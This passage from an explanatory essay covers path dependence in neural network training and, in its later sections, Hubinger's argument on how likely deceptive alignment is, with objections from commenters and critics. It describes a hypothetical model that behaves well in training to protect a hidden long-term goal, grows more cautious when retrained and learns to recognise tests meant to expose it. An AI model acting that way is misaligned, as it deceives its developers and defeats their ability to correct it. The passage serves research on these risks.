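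Not every architecture favours good solutions this strongly. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that guessing does worse than gradient descent in some cases. In matrix factorisation, where a network of linear layers fills in the missing entries of a table, guessing did better in deeper networks and worse in wider ones, while gradient descent did well throughout. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, wider networks gave better random fits.

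All this evidence concerns how well the typical solution scores, not which rule a particular network learns. A training recipe can also change how closely the outcome follows the architecture's bias. Das and colleagues found that good recipes remove the effect of the starting scale.

### When early features decide what comes next

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), whose Alignment Forum post is the source of the looser definition in the first section, propose that path dependence arises mainly because a feature learned early can remove the need for another. Once the early feature has reduced the loss, little gradient remains to build an alternative, just as the pathway with a head start took over in the example of the two duplicate inputs. They also suggest that some features consist of several parts that are useless on their own, so training reaches these features only if something else has already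 built the parts.

Other mechanisms can make path dependence low. Late in training, a better solution may replace what the network learned earlier. The usual example is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples, scores badly on new ones for a long time, and then learns the general rule. Alternatively, there may be so many low-loss routes between solutions that early training doesn't lock the network into one of them.

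Hebbar and Hubinger remained mostly agnostic and proposed eight questions for experiments:

- How much do runs with different seeds differ?
- How much do small changes in the set-up matter?
- Do the trained models fall into distinct clusters?
- Does a run stay in its cluster after a small nudge?
- Can a half-trained model predict the finished one?
- How much can an early intervention change the result?
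- Do circuits that form early survive?
- Can a formula rank the possible solutions without following training step by step?

They guessed, without evidence, that the answers would be correlated, forming a "general factor" of path dependence. There are at least two separate kinds of predictability, and a training process could have both or neither. One is whether similar runs end alike, and the other is whether a model's early state predicts its final one.

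Whether early properties persist matters for safety checks. If they do, a developer can inspect a model halfway through training, when it is simpler, and expect the findings to hold for the finished model. But two companies following slightly different procedures might get models that behave very differently. If early properties don't persist, the companies' models may behave similarly, but the halfway inspection is of little use.

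One person pointed out in reply that induction heads form at about the same stage in models of many sizes, which counts against path dependence. Another noted that large systems train with AdamW, not plain SGD, so results about SGD may not apply. A third expected the most important path dependence to come from models that influence their own training data, as in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own actions. This is hard to ignore in practice, although it falls outside the first section's definition, which holds the data set fixed.

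Someone was willing to bet that most current architectures have essentially no path dependence. In reply, another person described a two-layer network with 500 neurons per layer, trained on toy data. Training the network for about 100 steps with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, then removing the penalty, produced a different decision boundary from training without the penalty throughout. The difference lasted for at least 5,000 more steps.

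The same commenter argued that even if all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts led to the same result, a simple early intervention could still produce the exception, since specifying it takes only about 50 bits, or 50 yes-or-no choices. The other side accepted this but wouldn't call it path dependence, because the path would make no difference in the runs that actually occur. They disagreed more about the term than about how networks behave. Comparing random seeds shows only what usually happens, so agreement between seeds doesn't prove that an early intervention couldn't change the result.

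### The argument about deceptive alignment

Hubinger used the two possibilities in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk published the same year. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. By assumption, it behaves the same in training as a model with the intended goal, so only the biases of training can determine which of the two a developer gets.

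He supposes training so varied that no model can do well without fully understanding what its developers want. Three kinds of model could then perform perfectly. The first has the developers' goal built in. The second has a pointer to that goal, so it pursues whatever it learns that they want. The third, the deceptive model, has some unrelated long-term goal and does what its developers want so that training won't change that goal.

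For high path dependence, the argument runs through a sequence of steps:

1. The model first acquires rough substitutes for the intended goal. In one experiment, an agent in a video game learned to move right instead of to reach a coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand edge.
2. Improving these substitutes soon brings diminishing returns, so training also improves the model's knowledge of the world, including how its own training works. This happens before the substitutes are perfect.
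3. Extending a substitute goal into the long term is a small change. It immediately gives the model a reason to use everything it knows about what its developers want. Building an accurate goal or pointer would take many separate corrections.
4. After that change, performance is equally good whatever the long-term goal is, so the gradient no longer alters it.

For low path dependence, Hubinger ignores the order in which a model learns things and asks which solution is simplest. All three models need the same knowledge and the same ability to plan, so he compares only the length of their goals' descriptions. The developers' goal may be complicated, and so may a good pointer to it. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, which leaves many more options, including very simple ones. A preference for fast computation would count against the deceptive model, because it has to work out at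 every turn why it should behave well. Hubinger doubts that this helps much, since networks just large enough to fit their data tend to generalise badly, which suggests that a strong preference for less computation would make models worse.

So he thought both worlds were risky, and leaned slightly towards low path dependence. He suggested that developers could inspect the model before it becomes deceptive and steer its early goals if path dependence is high, but would have to change what training favours if it is low. In either world, he expected that retraining a model caught in deception would mostly make it more cautious about when to act.

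### Does the argument need a path?

A commenter on the talk questioned whether its premises produce path dependence at all. Suppose each step reduces the loss on the whole training set and training never moves between states with equal loss. The commenter said that, with fixed data, the updates are then the same whichever part of the data is used to calculate them, so the order of the data has no effect.

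The objection is too strong as a claim about real training, because batches have different gradients and their order can matter, as it did for the single neuron with two examples. But it does expose a gap in the argument. Hubinger's four steps describe a route that he expects most runs to share. If they do, a developer needs to understand how training proceeds but doesn't need a record of the particular run. Otherwise, the argument needs an estimate of how often runs take that route.

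One critic of the simplicity argument replied that a deceptive model also needs a full specification of the training objective, and a pointer to it, or it couldn't imitate good behaviour. If so, the description of the final goal may not be the biggest difference between the models. Nobody can check this yet, because no one knows how to measure the length of a goal inside a network. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, rejects the conclusion more broadly. He lists four properties that deceptive alignment depends on, beginning with goal-directed behaviour, and expects developers to keep pretraining models on text and then training them to follow directions within ethical limits.

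### Do early dispositions survive later training?

Both sides need to know what happens to a tendency a model acquires early. Later training can work against it, be unrelated to it or depend on it, and the results may be very different in each case.

The recent experiments in earlier sections mostly concern tendencies that later training neither rewards nor penalises. In Cheng and colleagues' model, the benefit of starting with logical proofs lasted through training on a much larger amount of English text, but nothing in that text penalised it. The trace of training order that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found became much weaker with mixed training, and the seed's effect on word frequencies faded with more text.

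These results are mixed evidence for Hubinger's fourth step. A tendency that the loss doesn't penalise can last a long time, but updates made for other reasons can also gradually weaken it. Springer and colleagues (2025) found that longer pretraining makes models more sensitive to changes in their weights, which is another reason not to assume that early tendencies become harder to change as training continues.

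A deceptive model's good performance would depend on its goal, so removing the goal would raise the loss. That might protect the goal better than the trace in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model was protected. Replacing the goal with another long-term goal wouldn't raise the loss, so weight decay or noise might still move the model from one to the other. If weight decay favoured goals that need smaller weights, the final goal could depend less on early experience and more on simplicity, even in a network that had taken the route Hubinger describes. Hubinger makes an exception for regularisation in his fourth step, and that exception may be large.

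These experiments leave most of Hubinger's other premises untested. The copies of BERT support the idea that training runs that perform equally well can learn different rules, and the random-sampling tests support the idea that simple functions dominate on small problems. Neither result shows that a model will understand its own training before it has the right goal, that making a goal long-term takes only a small change to the weights, or that a deceptive model has a shorter description than an honest one. Testing those claims would require a way to identify a model's goals that doesn't rely on its good behaviour in training. Hubinger suggests giving models apparent opportunities to defect. He expects this to expose some early deceptive models, but to stop working once models can recognise the test.
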